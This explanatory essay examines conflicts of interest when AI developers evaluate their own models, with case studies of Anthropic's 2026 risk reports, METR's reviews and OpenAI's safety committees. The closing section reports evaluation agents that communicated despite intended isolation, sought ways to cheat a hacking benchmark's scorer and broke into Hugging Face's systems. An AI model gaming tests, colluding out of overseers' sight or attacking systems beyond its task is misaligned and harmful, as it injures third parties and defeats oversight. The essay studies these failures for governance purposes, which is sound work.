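# Independent review boards and the conflict of interest in AI developers' safety evaluations

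## How AI developers judge their own models, and where the conflict of interest lies

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for danger before releasing them. A safety evaluation is a test or study of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, or tends to do so, such as by deceiving its users. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. The company that built the model usually designs the evaluation, runs it, interprets the results and chooses what to publish. It also earns money if the model goes on sale.

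Medicine has long faced similar conflicts of interest. A doctor who runs a drug trial may own shares in the drug's maker, and a company that pays for a trial wants it to succeed. The clearest account of what is wrong with such arrangements comes from medical ethics, as does the institutional review board (IRB), the US committee that must approve covered research on human subjects before it starts.

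### What a conflict of interest is

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. He was writing in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* for doctors who were arguing about industry money. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes the definition with Thompson's examples, in which a patient's welfare and the validity of research are primary interests and financial gain is a secondary one.

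The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) kept this structure but changed one element, defining a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a *risk* of undue influence. A conflict therefore exists whether or not the influence ever occurs. The book's second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, adds that the finding is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Someone with a conflict of interest can behave perfectly well, but the research that the committee reviewed suggests that influence can work unconsciously and that even small gifts may have an effect.

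People accused of a conflict of interest often ask to be judged on their actual decisions instead. The National Academies give several reasons to refuse this request. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and qualified experts may be able to judge it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side.

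The Institute of Medicine judges how serious a conflict of interest is by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, when it is longer-lasting and deeper, and when the decision-maker has more discretion. AI developers rank high on all of these because their revenue is large, their commercial interest is permanent and, as the next pages describe, their discretion is wide. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the result a "structural conflict of interest", in which a company pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own systems are too risky to release. They add that safety teams can be pressured to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

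The medical evidence that such conflicts change results is suggestive. Articles on company-sponsored trials are more likely than others to draw conclusions that favour the company's product, but the Institute of Medicine notes that this may be because companies fund trials they expect to succeed. It also reports that systematic reviews sponsored by drug companies tended to reach favourable conclusions even when their own analysis was unfavourable. Choosing promising drugs to test cannot explain why a review's conclusions would be more favourable than its analysis supports.

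### One model, from training to release

Suppose that a developer has just trained a model and hopes to release it in six weeks. Its rules for judging the model are in a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers to look for, what safeguards they call for and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are real examples. (OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

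The developer first chooses what to test. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It adds a danger to this list only if the danger meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. Dangers that don't meet all five go into a second group for further study. That group includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. The criteria are sensible, but OpenAI both wrote them and decides which dangers meet them.

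The choice of which version of the model to test matters as much. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test can measure what the model knows or what it will agree to do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in four models that were already ageing. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%. Publishing only the knowledge scores would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, while publishing only the refusals would make o1 look similar to Gemini, although o1 knew far more and would be more dangerous if somebody got past its safeguards. The figures are rough because the researchers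 had no access to versions without safeguards and used a public test as a stand-in, but the point about selective reporting does not depend on the exact numbers.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They can give it tools, more time, several attempts or better instructions. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

The imagined developer has 100 hacking tasks and has decided that a model which solves at least 60 of them needs stronger safeguards before release. The testers allow the model a modest amount of computation per task, and it solves 54, which is below the threshold. Another team gives the same model ten times as much computation and lets it revise its answers. It solves 66, so the launch has to wait. Both scores are correct, and the first team did nothing dishonest. It didn't test further because it had a deadline, long runs cost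 money, and the result it already had was welcome.

The numbers are invented, but a gap of 12 points is realistic. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with budgets well above the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

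The gains behind these averages varied widely from model to model, the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and in half of the runs the testers told the model whether each answer was right, which a real user often could not do. The larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on a medical test and a software test, so more effort does not always reveal more ability, and nobody knows in advance where it will. In hacking exercises, the domain closest to the imagined case, all ten models examined were still improving at the highest budget, 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may understate the ability of this year's.

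The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. Real thresholds are mostly descriptions, not numbers like the imagined one. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for cyberattacks at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling them up, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. Somebody has to decide which test results show that a model fits these descriptions. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research applies when Anthropic itself determines that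 the conditions hold. It has had to make that decision in its 2026 risk reports, where it publishes its arguments about how much risk its models pose.

Staff have the most discretion here. If the imagined model solves 66 tasks, a staff member may object that the tasks are easier than attacks on real companies, and may well be right. But staff who hope to launch will look harder for objections to a score of 66 than to a score of 54. Even if every objection is sound, raising them only against unwelcome results biases the judgement.

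At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders then recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Commercial interest can influence such decisions through an argument about the public good. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is true, deciding whether to continue is what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, a hard choice between two legitimate duties. But continuing also protects the company's revenue. Outsiders cannot tell which consideration mattered more, and the people who made the decision may not know either.

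Last, the developer publishes some of its test results, usually in a system card, a document released with the new model. NPR found that these cards can give few details of how the company obtained the results. Some omissions are necessary, since a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic redacts its risk reports to protect details such as its training methods. But Brundage and colleagues note that readers can seldom tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

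### The case for letting developers do it

Developers have good arguments for keeping evaluation in-house. They know how they trained the model, can test it without its safeguards, can look at its internal workings and employ many of the people who best understand such systems. Outside evaluators often get only a few days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before its release but got four. A voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An outsider who knows too little about a model may judge it less accurately than its developer would, even with the developer's conflict of interest. The science outsiders rely on is also unsettled. Evaluators told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world.

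Developers also have reasons to avoid a disaster, which would drive away customers and invite lawsuits and regulation. They sometimes make decisions that go against their short-term interest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

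That episode is evidence that self-assessment doesn't always end in approval. But it followed a serious security incident involving OpenAI's own systems, so it is weaker evidence of what a developer does when nothing has yet gone wrong. The self-interest argument is also incomplete, because a company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe but keeps most of the profit from an early launch, and competition pushes it to launch before its rivals do. Anthropic itself concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

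The developer's advantages are much stronger reasons for it to produce the evidence than for it to make the final judgment about what the evidence means. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposed a similar division, in which developers would build the basic risk analysis and outsiders would check, challenge or extend it with independent information.

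### Four jobs of oversight

"Outside review" can mean several jobs, which medicine and finance give to different bodies. An IRB approves research on people before it begins. While a trial runs, a data monitoring committee independent of the sponsor watches the accumulating results and can recommend stopping the trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Accounting firms audit companies by checking whether their financial statements are true and meet a stated standard.

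A call for "an IRB for AI" can blur the differences between these jobs. An IRB does not decide whether a drug goes on sale, so someone who wants an outside body to block the release of a dangerous model is asking for something closer to the FDA. A licence at the point of sale would come too late for dangers that arise before release, while staff are training a model or using it inside the company. OpenAI accepts this by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical threshold. An audit can cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, but it usually produces a report, which does not by itself stop development or release.

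### Six questions to ask of any reviewer

Reviewers who do the same job can still differ greatly in independence and power. Six questions bring out most of the differences.

- **Who appoints them?** A company that picks its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on having outsiders replicate its tests, partly because outside testing happens only when OpenAI considers it warranted.
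- **Who pays them?** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates contractors who work for the developer from third parties with no commercial ties to it. Payment need not be in cash. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, told readers of one of its reports that access to unreleased models and free use of AI products gave it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, NPR notes, although it takes no other payment from them.
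- **What can they see?** The answer covers the model without its safeguards, internal records and staff, and also the time to make use of them.
- **Can they stop anything?** Some reviewers can forbid a step, others can only recommend, and many can do no more than report.
- **What can they publish?** A developer may hold a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information from a report, or a veto over the whole report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats full editorial control as a minimum condition of independence, together with a ban on payments that depend on the result.
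- **Who checks them?** Reviewers can be careless or too friendly as well. US accounting firms answer to a public oversight board, which makes them describe in writing, before they accept a client and every year afterwards, any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

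## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: a developer rules on its own threshold

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. In each, it had to judge whether its models were close to a capability threshold it had written itself, for AI that can take over the work of AI researchers. METR reviewed both judgements with access to unpublished material, so readers can compare Anthropic's judgements with an outsider's view of much the same evidence.

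The danger behind this threshold is indirect, and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes it as a loop in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this process). If a developer hands much of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next, more capable model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner, and staff have less time at each step to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

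### A survey of 16 staff

In February Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument starts from the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company understands AI research better than any other field, so it treated the model's weakness in AI research as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields.

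A developer would normally support such a claim with tests. But Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning it scored so well that they could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

METR obtained the survey questions. The one it considered most important asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months. Staff were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

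Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is AI Safety Level 4, a step on the company's own risk scale. In the even-handed opening line, Anthropic told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The label on the table containing the crucial question was less even-handed, because it referred to capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do. It described the survey's framing as "rule-out" and recommended more neutral wording, but considered the problem minor.

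Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. It messaged these five directly, then wrote in the risk report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." According to Anthropic, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.

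It is reasonable to check whether people have understood a question, but Anthropic checked only with those whose answers implied high risk. Suppose that four people misread the question, and two made the model look too capable while two made it look too weak. The messages would correct only the first pair, so the final count would be more reassuring than the staff's real beliefs even though every correction was right. METR added that an employee may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that the pressure was strong in this case, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

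### Why "under 50%" cannot show that risk is very low

Sixteen people would all choose "under 50%" whether they each put the chance at 1% or at 45%, so the unanimous result doesn't show whether they think a replacement researcher is very unlikely or nearly as likely as not. METR likewise notes that the answers to this question are compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%.

The number of respondents does not solve the problem. All 16 were estimating the chance of the same event, and they probably relied on much of the same information, so their answers of "under 50%" do not together imply a probability far below 50%. Multiplying one half by itself 16 times gives 1 in 65,536, but that is the chance of 16 independent events all happening when each has a 50% chance. If 16 weather forecasters each say that there is a 40% chance of rain, the chance of rain is still about 40%.

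The weakness grows if a company uses the same survey for successive models. If every respondent privately gave each of five models a 30% chance of reaching the threshold, all five would pass unanimously. But if the staff were right and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one model reached the threshold would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. If every respondent put the chance under 1% for all five models, the same calculation would give a probability below 5%.

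Anthropic could reply that a model which replaces a junior researcher is not yet a catastrophe. The overall risk is the chance that the model reaches this level multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe follows if it does. If the first is 30% and the second is 1 in 1,000, the risk is 0.03%, which many people would call very low. But that result depends almost entirely on the second probability, which needs its own evidence. Anthropic had built its case on the first because it was focusing on what the model could do, and its evidence for that came mainly from the survey.

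More precise answers would help only if staff can judge such things well. METR doubts they can, because its own research has shown how hard it is to get accurate answers about AI's effect on people's work. Even measuring the effect directly is hard. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that AI tools made software developers take 19% longer on tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. When some of the same developers took part in a later study, METR estimated that the tools made them 18% faster, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR believes the tools had become more helpful by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much, because of problems with who took part. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of estimating how much a model could do with better tools, which is the problem of elicitation. METR was especially sceptical of their answers about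 models they had not used for long.

### METR agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

METR published its review in May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if that had been its only evidence.

Apart from the problem with the survey, METR said that Anthropic needed to argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, though METR thought this was likely. Anthropic had also focused on *full* automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction, no model would have fully replaced the researchers, but progress could still become dramatically faster, with many of the same dangers. METR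 therefore marked itself "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. Anthropic also sent METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material useful but not sufficient by itself.

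The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but this kind of evidence exists only after a release, so it cannot help someone decide whether to release a model. A reviewer who had to approve the release beforehand would have had to ask for better evidence or decide on a weak case. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and that it would have called some of the problems critical if the answers had not been good enough.

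METR also found an error in how Anthropic had counted the answers. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic counted that person as having said so. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR's corrected summary was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. One answer in 16 makes little difference to such a weak survey, but the error favoured the company, and a reader of the published report could not have found it. METR found it because, as an outside reviewer, it could ask Anthropic questions and Anthropic answered them.

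METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the report as it stood and listed the miscount as a significant issue. The updated version omitted the miscount because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. The updated version also omitted a smaller complaint: the survey question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of its report and so slightly overstated the result. METR advises readers to use the original, which is sensible because the updated version alone would make the report Anthropic first published look better than it was.

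The process was slow compared with the pace of model releases, and the public could use Opus 4.6 throughout. Anthropic shared a supplementary document on 6 March. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and the two finished versions followed almost two weeks later.

Anthropic also had considerable power over the result. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it reviewed the text before publication and could redact sensitive information, although METR could say whether it had. Anthropic redacted nothing. Because the arrangement was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review, but it did not. Anthropic let METR tell people from the start that a review was under way. This gave some protection because outsiders might have noticed if no review appeared, though they would not have known what it said.

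Even an unused veto can influence a review, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to write something the developer will accept. METR's willingness to publish a critical review is evidence that the veto had little or no such effect here, but a less confident organisation might have been more cautious. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. It took no payment for the review apart from the kind of free access described earlier.

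### The August report

Anthropic's second report, published on 14 August, was a much harder case. It ran to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than in February. The company's best tests of the relevant abilities were saturated. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

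In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend, from very low to low. It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that only wanted to look safe would probably not have volunteered this. But Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, which shows that a developer can be honest about its safeguards and still be wrong about them.

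The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's own governance, could request an outside review of the report, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR's reviews came through its own arrangements with the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and a right to redact, and again made no redactions.

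Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Rodriguez explains, the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and so ruled that it had not yet reached its own threshold.

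The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

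The public sentence was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe an estimate of 1.3 as well as one of 1.97, and the difference determines how urgent the safeguards are. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. When an estimate is almost exactly at a threshold, choosing how to describe it is close to deciding whether the threshold has been met, and Anthropic, which would have to act on that decision, chose the description.

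In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July, the date the August report covers, was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A company that reaches such a threshold without acknowledging it can still be safe at that moment, but it loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

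### How much faster was the research?

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on much deeper access. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including scores for unreleased models, measurements of training and computing power, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

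Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear definition of success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects doubt about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison. Different assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed could put the estimate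 anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The figure could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive. The index also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress in the more open-ended parts of research. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and growth in the index had sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

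Staff reported a much larger speed-up. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure individual productivity rather than how fast models improve. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run. If staff can feel 12 times faster while the company's models improve about twice as fast, their impressions are a poor basis for ruling on a threshold. Staff impressions were the main basis for the ruling in February, although in that case they pointed towards lower risk.

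METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

That share may decide whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. If the threshold refers to the total speed of progress, the difference between 1.9 and two is well within the uncertainty. If only AI's contribution counts, the figure is lower. The increase over the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. This assumes that the causes simply add up, which they may not. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra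 of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, judging from the assessment and the company's policy. Under that policy, Anthropic itself makes the official determination.

Outsiders could not have worked this out from Anthropic's product launches. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much easier to dispute for someone who looks only at public models. Between July and October, the company finished training three models that it had not released, and its staff were already using unreleased models for research. A review system that begins when a company plans to sell a model would have missed them.

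### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk intact but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including analysis of what might slow further progress. METR was allowed to say when redactions were important to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These terms were better than those of the spring review, which Anthropic could have suppressed entirely.

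Readers still cannot check the reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR's team disagreed about it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Relying on both METR and Anthropic is better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR does not earn money from Anthropic's models, but publishing the evidence would have been a larger improvement.

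Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but described it as a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

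The safety argument is serious, because publishing METR's evidence could do real harm if it included a method for doubling the speed of AI research. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL said could be the largest such offering ever. An outsider cannot tell how many of the redactions safety alone would justify, since safety and commercial interest are both reasons to hide the same information.

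Others besides METR could see the evidence without competitors seeing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A government body or a second evaluator could also read it in confidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow. No such reader took part in this assessment, so there was no good check on METR's review.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands under its safety framework and what new precautions it is taking. The analysis could explain Anthropic's reading of the threshold, but it would be another self-assessment, and Anthropic would again choose how much evidence to show.

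### Rules that a developer can rewrite

Anthropic decides whether it has reached a threshold, and it can also change what the threshold requires. In February 2026, the month of its first risk report, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

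Anthropic's reason, as described earlier, was that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. This may be correct, but the argument becomes more persuasive to a company as competition increases, which is also when a pause would cost it the most money. The original pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold in those circumstances.

The revision dropped a commitment about what Anthropic would do, but it also committed the company to disclosure by making regular risk reports a central part of the policy. Without those reports, METR would have had no survey to criticise in the spring and no sentence about a "factor of 2" to compare with the private version. Outsiders can use disclosure to show that a company is wrong, but they need some other power to make it change course.

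OpenAI has also been updating its safety framework, and a developer may have good reasons to do so, since the early versions described systems that nobody had yet built. An outside evaluator, however, can judge a company only against the rules in force at the time. METR could tell Anthropic that it had plausibly crossed its threshold, but it could not stop Anthropic from moving the threshold or requiring less when a model crosses it.

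## OpenAI's safety committees and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI divides safety decisions among several internal bodies, so that the people who test a model do not also decide whether to release it. In July 2026, during a safety evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built its review process mostly around releases, but it had never intended to release the main model involved.

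### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two documents that the company's staff prepare first. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections around the model and how well they work.

The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews both reports and judges how much risk remains. It can then recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. It also approves the company's threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. In practice the group can delay a launch by asking for more work, but it cannot forbid one because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The group's members work for the company whose launches they assess, and the executives above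 them are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. The board created the committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, OpenAI re-formed it without him, as a group of four directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general announced new terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. Under these terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's thresholds would allow it.

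That is the strongest power in the chain because it does not require management's agreement. But the committee is still part of OpenAI. The board chooses its members, who learn about new models largely from briefings by the executives whose decisions they oversee.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the company's rules, gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which reported regularly to the advisory group. OpenAI dissolved this team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The same work may continue under other managers, but if the entry is right, the advisory group no longer has one team whose main job is to bring it evidence of catastrophic risk.

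OpenAI may also loosen the rules that these bodies apply if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the change to its rules, to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made the announcement, but they would have to trust the company on much of the rest.

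The rule for the most dangerous models has a similar weakness. When a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI writes that standard itself. The problem became practical on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to write a Critical standard, since the 2025 version had left it for later, but it was now doing so when an upcoming model might have to meet it.

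### A safety evaluation turns into an attack

OpenAI ran the July evaluations to learn how well several of its models could hack and which safeguards they would need. The incident centred on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent (a copy of a model that works through a task by itself) has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The main model was a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to the public.

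According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have, to find out what the models could do. That is good elicitation, but a test that brings out a model's full hacking ability is hazardous and needs strong containment.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not succeed honestly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents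 mainly wanted clues about how the test's scoring worked.

The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not, so an agent could have cheated and received full marks. This flaw could have made the models look better at the set task than they were, whereas discussion of flawed evaluations usually concerns tests that make a model look too weak. The ability that mattered most showed up outside the test.

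Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, saying that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. On 19 July its security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems, and the next day, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, its investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face. It had taken OpenAI nine days to learn that its models had been running commands on another company's servers. It notified Hugging Face and made the connection public on 21 July.

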